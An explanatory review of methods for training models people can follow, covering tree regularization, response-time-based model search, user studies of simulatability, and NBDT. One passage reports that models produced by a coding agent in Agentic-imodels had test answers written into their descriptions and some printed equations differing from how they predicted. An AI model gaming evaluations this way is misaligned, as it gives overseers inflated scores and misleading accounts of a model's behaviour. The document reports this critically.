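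One possible reason is that the network removes noise from the labels. Suppose 40 similar patients each have a 20% risk of death, and eight of them die. A tree trained on the real outcomes might add tests that happen to separate some of those eight from the rest. If the network gives all 40 a risk below 0.5, the distilled tree is trained on 40 identical labels, and splitting them would not improve its fit. TREPAN's result on heart disease, where the extracted tree was far more accurate than one learned directly from the data, fits this explanation.

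For *Regional Tree Regularization*, an HIV clinician compared two trees for a high-risk group of patients, one from a regularized network and one trained directly on the same group's data. He preferred the tree from the network because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus, which he could use to reason about drug resistance.

This is one person's opinion of one pair of trees, and the paper doesn't say whether he knew which was which. A tree with more genetic tests may be more useful to a specialist without predicting any better. He was also choosing between two trees, so his preference is better support for using a network to produce the tree than for using the network to make the predictions.

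Commenters in an online discussion of the 2018 paper made a similar point. One asked why anyone would use a neural network if the decision tree is interpretable. The post's author replied that the hope was to find a penalty that makes a network understandable while keeping its performance, and conceded that tree regularization doesn't do this. Another commenter suggested that if the extracted tree is about as accurate as the network, one could use the tree and treat the procedure as a neat way of training decision trees.

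That use avoids the central objection because the person follows the same model that makes the prediction. Fidelity to the network then matters much less than the tree's accuracy on real outcomes, and the method has to be compared with optimal sparse trees, which don't need a target network or a surrogate.

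## Using people's response times to choose a model

Tree regularization assumes that people find a model easier to follow when its average path is short. Lage and colleagues timed people instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a few hundred varied models on the same data.
2. Keep the ones whose accuracy is above a threshold.
3. Show one of these models to a group of people and time how long they take to predict its outputs.
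4. Use all the times so far to pick the next model to test, and go back to step 3.

When the budget for user studies runs out, the method returns the model that people simulated fastest.

The search chooses among the models from step 1 without changing them, so it finds a simple model only if step 1 happened to produce one. Tree regularization, by contrast, can push a network's weights towards a simpler boundary. But the search needs no gradient, so it could optimize anything a researcher can measure about how people work with a model.

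### A prior estimated from user studies

Lage and colleagues describe the search in terms of Bayesian statistics. For data $X$, they look for the model $M$ with the highest posterior probability:

$$p(M \mid X) \propto p(X \mid M)\,p(M).$$

The likelihood, $p(X \mid M)$, is high when the model fits the data. The prior, $p(M)$, does not depend on the data. Here it is an interpretability prior, which is higher for models that people find easy to use.

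Ordinary regularizers also correspond to priors. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is the sum of a data-fit term and a prior term, which correspond to the training loss and the penalty. The L1 penalty corresponds to a prior that favours weights near zero, and the tree penalty to a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda\Omega(W)}$. In both cases, a researcher chooses the formula in advance.

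A model gets the full likelihood as long as its error stays below a chosen tolerance. Above that, the likelihood falls, slowly at first and then exponentially. In the experiments, Lage and colleagues discarded models whose error exceeded the tolerance, so the remaining candidates all have the same likelihood, however accurate they are, and only the prior separates them.

The prior comes from the human-interpretability score (HIS), which rates a model on one input $x$:

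$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \begin{cases} \text{max-RT} - \text{mean-RT}(x, M) & \text{if mean-RT}(x, M) \le \text{max-RT} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here mean-RT is the average time people take to predict the model's output for $x$, and max-RT is a cap that excludes outliers. With a cap of 60 seconds, an average of 20 seconds gives an HIS of 40, and an average of 45 seconds gives an HIS of 15. The prior is proportional to the average HIS over all inputs. Since people can't answer questions about every input, Lage and colleagues estimate this average from a small sample.

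So the search minimizes response time among models whose predictive accuracy clears the threshold. Lage and colleagues also recorded how often people predicted the model's output correctly, but HIS doesn't include this, so a fast wrong answer raises it as much as a fast right one.

An accuracy threshold could lead to a poor choice. Suppose a tree classifies 95% of mushrooms correctly, and people who follow it make a mistake 15% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, those people classify about 81.5% of mushrooms correctly. They would do better with a tree that is only 90% accurate if they could follow it without mistakes, but that tree would fall below the threshold.

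### The candidates and their thresholds

Lage and colleagues used one synthetic dataset and three public ones:

| Data | Task | Candidates | Accuracy threshold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | two classes | 500 decision trees | 0.90 | slightly less with only the two easy features |
| Mushroom | edible or poisonous | 500 decision trees | 0.95 | 1.00 with the best trees |
| Census | income above $50,000 | 500 decision trees | 0.80 | 0.83 with the best trees |
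| Covertype | type of forest | 250 neural networks | 0.75 | 0.71 with logistic regression |

They set the mushroom and census thresholds a little below the best achievable accuracy so that many different trees would pass. On the census data, a passing tree is at most three percentage points less accurate than the best model. On the mushroom data the gap can be five points, so a tree that barely passes misclassifies one mushroom in 20, even though a perfect tree exists. The covertype threshold is harder to judge because the only comparison is with logistic regression, not the best network.

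To get varied trees, Lage and colleagues drew the settings at random, including a maximum depth between one and seven and a minimum leaf size of 1, 10 or 100 examples. They also varied how many features were available at each split, and used random splits instead of the best ones in some trees. For the networks, they varied the layers and penalties and trained up to four at a time, encouraging them to respond to different features.

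They don't report accuracy on held-out test data. The thresholds apply to the validation data, which they also used to prune the trees. This probably makes little difference, because the validation sets contain 1,600 mushrooms and 8,000 census records, so the sampling error in a tree's accuracy is about half a percentage point. It would matter more for a hospital with a few hundred patients, where some of the 500 trees could meet the threshold by luck.

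### Choosing the next model to test

Testing 500 trees on people would cost far too much, so a Gaussian process is used to choose which ones to test. This is a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Here each point is a model, and the value is how long people take to respond when using it. The prediction is fairly certain for a model similar to several already tested, and very uncertain for one unlike any of them.

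The next model to test is the one with the lowest value of

$$\mu(M) - \kappa\,\sigma(M),$$

where $\mu(M)$ is the predicted time, $\sigma(M)$ is its uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Lage and colleagues found that $\kappa = 1$ worked well.

Suppose the process predicts that people will take 27 seconds with model A, give or take 6, and 25 seconds with model B, give or take 2. Model A's value is 27 − 6 = 21 and model B's is 25 − 2 = 23, so people test A first. A's expected time is longer, but it has about a 12% chance of taking less than 20 seconds, compared with less than 1% for B. If people then need 30 seconds with A, the predicted times for models like A rise and become less uncertain, so people may well test B next.

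The predicted response times depend on which models count as similar. Lage and colleagues compare decision trees by how much each feature contributes to their predictions, and networks by how strongly the output responds to each feature. This comparison ignores size, so the process would predict the same response time for two trees that rely on the same features in the same proportions, even if one has five nodes and the other has 40. Lage and colleagues suggest better similarity measures as future work.

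Their settings for the process also allow for almost no measurement error, but average times from a handful of people are noisy. One unusually fast round could steer the search towards models that aren't really easier.

### Local trees for neural networks

For a neural network, the method gives people a small tree that imitates the network around one input. Lage and colleagues adapted this from Ribeiro and colleagues' technique for explaining single predictions. For an input $x$, it works as follows:

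1. Find the 20 nearest neighbours of $x$ in the data and use their spread to generate 10,000 new points around $x$.
2. Run the network on these points and label each one by whether it gets the same answer as $x$.
3. If more than 75% of the points have the same label, treat $x$ as far from the decision boundary and fit no tree.
4. Otherwise, balance the two groups and fit deeper and deeper trees, up to ten levels, until one matches the network on 90% of the points set aside for checking.

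An input far from the boundary gets the full score, equal to the cap. The network's prior is therefore proportional to

$$\text{share near the boundary} \times \text{average HIS there} + \text{share far from it} \times \text{max-RT}.$$

Suppose the cap is 60 seconds, 30% of inputs are near one network's boundary, and people take 20 seconds on the local tree for each of those inputs. The network scores 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. If 60% of inputs are near a second network's boundary and people take 12 seconds on each tree, that network scores 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 60 = 52.8. The first network scores higher even though people take longer to follow its local trees.

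Giving the full score to inputs far from the boundary overstates how well a person can simulate the network on them. Small changes to such an input rarely change the network's answer, but a person still needs a way to work out that answer, and she has no tree for it. By the strict definition of simulatability, she can't simulate the network there.

In a quiz on the local trees, people could also learn to answer without reading the trees. Each tree separates points that get the same answer as $x$ from points that don't, so the correct answer for $x$ itself is nearly always "the same".

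Lage and colleagues tried the neural-network version only in simulation. Everyone they timed followed a decision tree that was itself the model, so the tree's predictions could not differ from the model's. For a network, a person would also need a new tree for each input near the boundary, whereas tree regularization provides one tree for all inputs or for a whole region.

### Simulations without people

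The simulations replace human response time with one of four proxies: the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes in the tree, and the number of features the tree uses. Lage and colleagues treated one proxy as the true measure and checked what would happen if a researcher optimized another.

The researchers found that the best model by one measure could rank very badly by another. For example, of the trees compared earlier, the chain with seven extra tests for rare inputs has a shorter average path than the balanced tree but more than three times as many tests. A researcher would therefore choose the chain to minimize path length but the balanced tree to minimize the number of nodes. The measures disagreed in a very different pattern on the synthetic data than on the real datasets, so an artificial problem may be a poor guide to which proxy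 to use.

The second simulation calculated the right measure on only a few inputs, as a user study would have to. This usually led to a better choice of model than calculating the wrong measure precisely. The networks needed more inputs than the trees did.

This result supports small user studies less strongly than it seems to. Path length can be computed exactly for each input, while a person's time on the same input varies with how tired or careful she is. The simulation includes the error from using few inputs but not the error from using few people. For decision trees, two of the four measures also don't depend on the input, since the number of nodes in a tree is fixed. A single input therefore gives their exact value.

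The third simulation tested the search itself. Lage and colleagues ran it 100 times for each measure, with ten models per run, and compared it with 1,000 random draws of ten models. The search found better-ranked models for all four measures. Random draws are a weak baseline, though, because among 500 candidates with no ties, the best of ten random picks ranks about 45th on average.

### Timing machine learning researchers

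For the human experiments, Lage and colleagues recruited graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. Each quiz had eight questions about one tree. People saw a diagram of the tree and a list of feature values, and had to give the tree's prediction. The inputs were the same for every tree. After each round, the researchers used the Gaussian process and the group's average response time to choose the next tree. After ten rounds, the same people took two more quizzes on trees that scored best on one of the proxy measures.

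Average response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets, and people's accuracy stayed above 85%. The search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one that used the fewest features on the census data, although it had no access to any of these measures. Lage and colleagues conclude that different kinds of simplicity matter to people on different datasets.

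The evidence for this is thin, because none of the differences in response time was statistically significant. Each dataset also had only one run, and another run could have started from a different tree and ended with a different one. The mushroom result is consistent with tree regularization's choice of path length, but the census result points to a quantity that path length doesn't measure.

Practice could explain part of the fall in times, because people always had more experience by the time they saw the later trees. To check this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about two seconds faster, which the researchers consider small compared with the fall in the experiment. But this doesn't show how much the other participants improved. Testing the first tree again at the end would have been a more direct check.

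The final response times were about the same as those for the two trees chosen by proxy measures. Someone who had guessed the right proxy could therefore have found a tree that people could use about as quickly, without timing anyone. The user study is useful mainly when nobody knows which proxy to trust, and the first simulation suggests that a wrong guess can lead to a poor choice of model.

The quiz also listed only the features that the tree uses, while a doctor would have to find those values in a patient's full record. Trees with many different features would therefore probably be slower to use at work than they were in the quiz.

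### The pilot on Mechanical Turk

Lage and colleagues had first hoped to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The next tree depends on the results of the last quiz, and it is hard to bring the same workers back each time, so each tree needed a new group. The pilot compared two trees, with 16 questions per person and a payment of $2:

| Tree | People | Average time | Standard error | Median time |
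|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium path length | 33 | 31.62 s | 3.01 s | 26.86 s |
| Long path length | 24 | 30.94 s | 2.28 s | 30.32 s |

People's mean response time was slightly shorter on the tree with long paths, but their median response time was more than three seconds longer on that tree. Both differences are well within the noise, so the pilot can't show which tree is easier.

Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run with groups of this size would cost about $1,000, but those groups would have been too small. Going by the standard errors above, a study would need about 130 people per tree, between four and five times as many as in the pilot, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five seconds.

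Response times varied less among the researchers in the main experiment because the same people took every quiz. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will actually use the model, who should know the task better and be more patient. But clinicians' time is expensive, and each person must answer 96 questions in a full run.

### Learning a general formula from people

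One way to save on user studies is to collect the answers once and use them for many models. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, did this for models that are mathematical formulas. In an online survey, 334 people calculated the outputs of formulas or judged how a formula behaves as one variable changes, and rated their confidence. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a simple equation to the result, as a percentage:

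$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_{\text{o}} - 3.4\,n_{\text{nao}} - 4.5\,n_{\text{naoc}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the size of the formula, counting each variable, constant and operation. The other terms are the number of operations ($n_{\text{o}}$), the number that go beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines ($n_{\text{nao}}$), and how deeply these are nested ($n_{\text{naoc}}$).

For example, $x + 3y$ has five parts, two of them operations, so it scores 79.1 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 77.1. The formula $\sin(\cos x)$ has only three parts but scores 66 at most, because both of its operations are non-arithmetic and one is inside the other. With a penalty on size alone, the second formula would score higher.

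Virgolin and colleagues then searched for formulas with a low error and a high score. At the same level of trade-off between the two goals, these were at least as accurate as formulas from a search that minimized size. The equation is still a proxy, but it comes from people's answers instead of a researcher's intuition. It explains only about half of the variation in those answers. It is also based on how correct and confident the answers were, whereas the HIS is based on response time.

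### Models for individual users

A single equation or an average response time can't reflect differences between people. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) let each user steer the search for formulas while it ran. The user repeatedly saw two formulas and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A small neural network learned from these choices to score new formulas, and the system showed the user those for which its scores were least certain. A session took about ten minutes.

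The 61 engineering students who tried it moderately preferred the personalized formulas. Among the more complex formulas for predicting house prices, they preferred the personalized ones by 20% over those a search had chosen for small size. On credit data, they preferred the small formulas by about 7%. The personalized formulas were sometimes slightly less accurate. The students didn't know what the variables stood for, so they were judging how a formula looked, not whether it made sense.

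The closest recent successor to the search by Lage and colleagues is *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* by Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025). The "Rashomon effect" is the observation that many different models can predict about equally well. The study used 92 such models of demand for rental bikes. Each model adds up a separate curve for each feature it uses, plus one to three terms for pairs of features. Participants with management experience rated how helpful different models were, and an algorithm used each person's ratings to choose which model to show next. Like the Gaussian process, the algorithm balanced showing models that seemed good against showing ones whose quality was still uncertain.

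Of the 108 participants, 53 received a model chosen from their own ratings and 55 received a random one. Each participant then wrote five business insights from their model. The personalized group's insights scored 1.82 on average and the control group's scored 1.88, which is not a significant difference. The two groups rated their models about equally useful, at 5.98 and 5.97 out of 7.

The 53 people in the personalized group ended up with 44 different models. Rosenberger and colleagues emphasize this as evidence that people's needs differ, but it isn't, because picking one of the 92 models at random for each person would give about 40 different models. The consistency of each person's ratings is better evidence, but it didn't lead to better work.

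Alternatively, people could look through the good models themselves. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that showing users sets of equally good models would make it easier to bring human interaction into interpretable machine learning. A domain expert could then pick a model using criteria that a timed quiz doesn't measure, such as whether its features make medical sense.

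### Asking people what belongs in the model

Lage and Doshi-Velez, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later moved human feedback into training. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020), they build models from concepts such as "anxiety", each of which is a list of medical codes. The user starts each list with one code. The algorithm then proposes other codes that would improve the predictions and that the user seems likely to accept, and she accepts or rejects each one. A logistic regression makes the final prediction from the concepts.

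This addresses a problem that response time can't detect, since a person can quickly follow a tree whose features mean nothing to her. But on one of the two tasks, the concept model was much less accurate than a random forest, which combines many trees. For predicting whether a restaurant had good reviews, the concept model was 78.0% accurate and the random forest was 93.5% accurate. For predicting psychiatric prescriptions, the accuracies were 60.6% and 67.0%. The users were also simulated, and accepted any code from a list the researchers had written beforehand.

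*PREF-XAI* by Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) also relies on simulated users. Its method explains a neural network's prediction with if-then rules. The user ranks a few of these rules, and the method uses her ranking to infer how much weight she gives to each feature and to qualities such as shortness. It then ranks all the other rules that apply. In an example with tumour data, the top three included two rules that the user hadn't ranked, which matched her true preferences.

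However, the example also shows that a short ranking can provide little information about a user's preferences. The simulated user's largest weight was on short rules, but the method estimated this weight as zero. Eight of the ten rules she ranked had exactly three conditions, so her ranking contained little information about her preference for short rules. The test also favours the method because the simulated users follow the same kind of formula that the method fits.

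### Replacing people with language models

Language models are a tempting replacement for the people in step 3 because they can take thousands of quizzes at little cost. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a type of prediction model to improve both its accuracy and its score on a simulatability test. A language model took the test by reading a printed description of the fitted model and answering questions about it, such as what the fitted model predicts for a given input. The resulting models had better combinations of accuracy and test score than 16 standard methods.

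Some of the gains were not real. Several models did much worse on new questions than on those available during the search, and Singh and colleagues found that many of these models had the answers to the original questions written into their descriptions. Other designs printed a simplified equation but made predictions with a more precise model, so a person reading the equation, like a doctor reading an imperfect distilled tree, could misjudge what the model would predict.

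Singh and colleagues designed their score for AI agents that analyse data, and say it is unclear how well it measures what people can follow. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that language models can bypass the explanation when they simulate a model, in which case their success would not show whether the explanation helps.

A direct comparison suggests that people are hard to replace. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied explanations meant to help people recognize AI-written text. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a simulator to predict what people would decide after reading an explanation. They then trained a language model to write explanations that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

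In a new experiment, people who read these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the text. When Shu and colleagues trained the simulator on a language model's decisions instead, people were right only 55.2% of the time, probably because the language model imitated people poorly. With the original explanations, it was right 76.4% of the time and the volunteers 51.3%.

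They aim to improve people's decisions about a text, whereas Lage and colleagues aim to improve how fast people can simulate a model. But one of their results is relevant to any method that asks users which model they like. Explanations trained on 18,891 choices that people made between pairs of explanations led to accuracy at least eight percentage points lower than explanations trained on people's actual decisions.

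## Whether shorter trees are easier for people to follow

The tree regularization papers offer little evidence that people find shorter paths easier to follow. In 2018, Wu and colleagues wrote that small decision trees are "easy for humans to simulate and thus understand and trust", but they didn't test this by timing people or scoring their answers. The longer 2021 article has no such test either, and its only evidence about people is comments from a few doctors.

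### What the doctors said

A specialist in sepsis treatment looked at the trees for intensive-care patients. He called the ventilation tree sensible because it tests oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate, which all reflect how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital was odder because it predicted death for some young patients with no organ failure and survival for other young patients who had it. According to Wu and colleagues, these predictions led to ideas about variables missing from the data.

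A simpler explanation is probably that the "on" and "off" outputs of the printed trees are swapped. As printed, the tree predicts death for 27,606 records of patients aged 64 or under with fairly good kidney function and enough platelets, and survival for 5,385 records of patients in the same age group with very poor kidney function. Both predictions make sense if the outputs are swapped back.

If the specialist saw the trees as printed, he noticed the effect of this error in one tree but not in the other. He could approve of the ventilation tree's tests without working through a patient's case, but working through one might have exposed the problem.

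An intensive-care physician examined nine regional trees for patients grouped by organ-failure score. He liked the groups because they matched how he already thinks about patients, and he confirmed that the coma score should be a key factor in ventilation. He wanted oxygen tested higher in the tree to better understand its effect on ventilation. He also noticed that the sedation and ventilation trees looked alike, and suggested grouping patients by ventilation as well as by organ failure.

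Wu and colleagues report that a physician who treats HIV was able to simulate the trees for his patients. He confirmed the link they had seen between viral load and mortality, and noted that the mortality trees include more drugs for patients with weaker immune systems. The printed trees fit this description if the labels "High", "Mid" and "Low" refer to immunity, since the trees with those labels test for one, two and three past drugs respectively.

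These comments show that specialists can read a tree, compare it with what they know and suggest improvements, which would be very hard with the network's raw weights. But they are weak evidence for the penalty, because Wu and colleagues don't report showing the doctors longer trees for comparison. They also don't say how many patients the HIV physician worked through, how long he took or how often he was right.

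Wu and colleagues also suggest that people may be able to simulate a tree with an APL of up to 10, but that a tree with an APL above 20 would be extremely hard or even impossible to understand. They give no user data for either number.

### Time and accuracy on longer paths

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran the most direct test of the assumption, although they weren't studying tree regularization. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The features had names like "a" and "b", so nobody could use outside knowledge. People worked out each model's answer for one input, then for a slightly changed version of it. The researchers analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best:

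| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with the trees, but 77% accuracy is not very high when guessing would get 50%. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of people followed it. With the neural network, people did no better than chance on the changed input, and some needed more than 30 minutes to simulate it.

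To compare the models, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs for each input. Each test in a tree takes three operations: looking up a value, comparing it and checking whether the path has reached a leaf. Their example tree takes 17 operations for an input at depth 5 and 32 for one at depth 10, which is three per test plus two. A tree's operation count therefore increases linearly with path length.

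Slack and colleagues found that people took longer as the operation count rose, and that their accuracy on the trees clearly fell. This is the best support for Wu and colleagues' choice of measure. However, Slack and colleagues only show the trend in scatter plots and don't estimate how many seconds or mistakes each extra test adds. Long paths also occur mostly in large trees, so we can't tell from the plots whether people struggled with the number of steps or with finding their way around a big diagram.

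Other research compares trees with networks, so it is weaker evidence about the penalty. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), apparently 15 people used a tree, a list of rules and a neural network to make decisions. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to use and interpret. This result is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether a tree with five tests is easier to follow than one with ten.

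### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Doshi-Velez's group at Harvard varied one kind of complexity at a time in two studies, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Both used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

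Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Participants saw the rules, a recommendation and some facts about an alien, and said whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed 367. They added a task in which people worked out a recommendation themselves, which is simulation, and another in which people judged whether changing one fact would change whether a given recommendation was right.

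The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to people's response times, counting correct answers only:

| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Spelling out concepts instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
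| One more repetition of the input terms | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts, which are names for combinations of conditions (such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing"), slowed people down the most. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when each rule spelled out the conditions. The researchers had expected concepts to help because they make the rules shorter.

Path length doesn't capture this difficulty, since a test on a patient's organ-failure score counts as one step even for someone who must first work out the score from several measurements. The difficulty is probably smaller for doctors, who use such scores every day, than for people who have just learned what "windy" means for an alien. Repeated terms mattered much less, and their effect was statistically significant in only one of the four experiments. A tree that tests age in several places may therefore be barely harder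 to follow than one that tests a different familiar feature each time.

The results for lines are harder to apply to trees. Someone reading a decision set scans all the lines for the one that applies, but someone following a tree can ignore every branch except the one they are on. The number of lines is therefore more like a tree's number of leaves than its path length. Lage, Chen and colleagues ask whether it is more urgent to reduce a tree's nodes or its average path length, but their experiments couldn't test this because they used decision sets, which have no paths.

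Even for decision sets, the size of the effect is uncertain. Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the first study and eight or nine in the second. The second study's text reports a significant effect of length only for food, but the p-values in its table are far lower for medicine.

Both studies conclude that complexity had little clear effect on accuracy. That seems too mild for the first study, whose figures imply that accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points per extra line for food and 1.7 for medicine, or about 9 and 14 points between two lines and ten. (This assumes the published weights come from a linear regression. The text describes a logistic one, but the weights' standard errors are far too small for that.) The second study found no such decline. In both, the researchers told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules may have slowed people down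 instead of causing more errors. A doctor in a hurry might answer faster and make more errors.

The second study is also relevant to auditing, because an auditor often wants to know how changing the input affects the prediction. Lage, Chen and colleagues found that people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about such changes than to answer simulation questions, and got them wrong more often. In the experiments on length, the estimates imply that if people answered 90% of simulation questions correctly, they would answer only 62% to 69% of questions about changes correctly.

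Trees may be better for questions about a changed input. In the study by Slack and colleagues, people were just as accurate on the changed input as on the original, and answered faster. But Slack and colleagues asked only for the new answer, while Lage, Chen and colleagues asked whether the change had made a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right, so people had to work out both cases.

### Remembering a tree, and liking it

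*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) judges trees against a limit of five to nine conditions, taken from a 2000 psychology paper. It argues that trees up to 20 levels deep give explanations well beyond what people can understand. The five-to-nine limit seems more relevant to memory than to simulation. Someone following a printed path can forget each test after answering it, so a path of 12 tests is slow to follow but still possible.

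In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), 16 people sorted rows of data into categories using the rules from a decision tree. They did well with the rules in view, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they worked from memory. A doctor could memorize the Michigan hospital's three questions, but to use any tree from memory, she has to remember all of it, including branches that few patients reach. The number of tests in the whole tree is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to memorize than the average path length.

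How a program displays the tree also matters. *EUCA* (2021) describes interviews in which people without technical training looked at different kinds of explanation. Several thought even a tree with two features and two levels was too much for the first screen. Others asked for the program to mark their position, so they could follow the one branch that applied to them. With such a display, the reader's effort should depend mostly on path length, as Wu and colleagues assume, but with a full printed diagram it probably also depends on the tree's overall size.

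Lage and colleagues (2018) cite a case, described by Lavrač in 1999, in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. One possible reason is that a longer tree includes more of the findings a doctor would normally consider. If so, doctors might find a very short tree careless even when it predicts just as well.

But people can prefer a model they follow less well. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict what an AI agent would do. On average, those with a decision tree answered more than one additional question correctly compared with those with a description in words. Yet people rated one of the written descriptions significantly more useful than the tree.

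The doctors' preference suggests that ease of simulation is only part of what they want from a tree, and what they want affects whether a hospital's staff would use it. The preference is no evidence that they would simulate a longer tree faster or more accurately.

### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

Even if shorter trees are easier to simulate, they may not lead to better decisions. The strongest evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. On the ordinary apartments, every version made the same predictions, so any difference in participants'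 behaviour came from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. Showing people how a model works therefore helped them simulate it only when the model was small, which fits the idea behind tree regularization.

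People's own estimates didn't improve when the model was easier to simulate. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so following it closely would have helped them. But their estimates differed from the visible two-feature model's predictions about as much as from the hidden eight-feature model's.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

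Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were so busy with the formula that they overlooked the odd layout. People who could simulate the model well might also have stuck too closely to the high price they had just worked out. Two more experiments fit these explanations. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and showing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, the researchers didn't ask people to simulate the model first, and showing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model. When a message warned them about the unusual layout, they corrected the model more, and the harm from showing the formula largely disappeared.

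These experiments used formulas and members of the public, so their results may not carry over to doctors using decision trees. A doctor knows much more about her patients than most people know about apartments in Manhattan, and a short tree has fewer numbers to distract her. But she could still focus on the tests and overlook something the tree leaves out. The ventilation tree that tests only the coma score would give the wrong answer for a fully alert patient whose breathing muscles are failing, and a doctor could simulate it perfectly without noticing the mistake. A stronger penalty makes such omissions more likely, because a shorter path tests fewer facts about each patient.

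A hospital could use the two measures that helped in the experiments, by asking doctors for their own judgement before they see the tree and by warning them about unusual patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect unusual cases, and hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. They haven't tested either suggestion in practice.

They also describe a clear benefit of a visible model, which is that reading the formula helped them design the misleading apartments. The large amount per bathroom showed them which layouts the model would misprice. An auditor with time to study a tree could look for weaknesses in the same way before a hospital starts using it. This might be a better use for a small tree than having doctors simulate it for each patient. For auditing, though, the size of the whole tree matters more than the average path length.

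## Other ways to train models that people can follow

Tree regularization leaves a hospital with two models, a network that makes the predictions and a tree that people read, and the two sometimes disagree. It also needs a surrogate network to estimate the tree's path length. Several other methods avoid one or both of these problems, but most don't give people a full procedure to follow.

### Trees built into the model

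*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) turned the last layer of an image classifier into a decision tree. That layer has one weight vector for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Normally, the classifier multiplies each vector by the image's features, which are numbers that earlier layers compute from the pixels, and picks the class with the highest result.

Wan and colleagues pair up classes with similar weight vectors, then pair up the resulting groups, until they have a tree with one class at each leaf. Each higher node gets the average of the weight vectors below it. At every node, the model gives each branch a probability, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along the path to its leaf.

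Suppose the model gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.52 and "animal" 0.48. Among vehicles it gives "car" 0.55, and among animals it gives "cat" 0.95. The probability of "cat" is 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.46 and that of "car" is 0.52 × 0.55 = 0.29, so the model predicts "cat". This way the model can recover from an uncertain early choice, but a person who takes the more likely branch at each step ends up with "car".

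Training adds a second prediction loss, based on the tree's class probabilities, to the ordinary one. The cost in accuracy is very small:

| Image collection | Ordinary network | Tree version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 77.23% | 76.60% |

With a smaller network on CIFAR100, adding the second loss raised the tree version's accuracy from 61.9% to 77.1%. This supports the idea behind tree regularization that training a network to suit a tree works better than fitting a tree to a finished network.

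However, a person can't simulate this tree, because each step, such as "Animal (90%)" or "Mammal (95%)", depends on features that have no names. The person can only judge whether the steps suit the picture. The node names also come from outside the model. Wan and colleagues name each node after the most specific category in WordNet, a database of nouns, that covers every class below it. If a node groups fish with boats because both appear in water, no WordNet category describes what they share.

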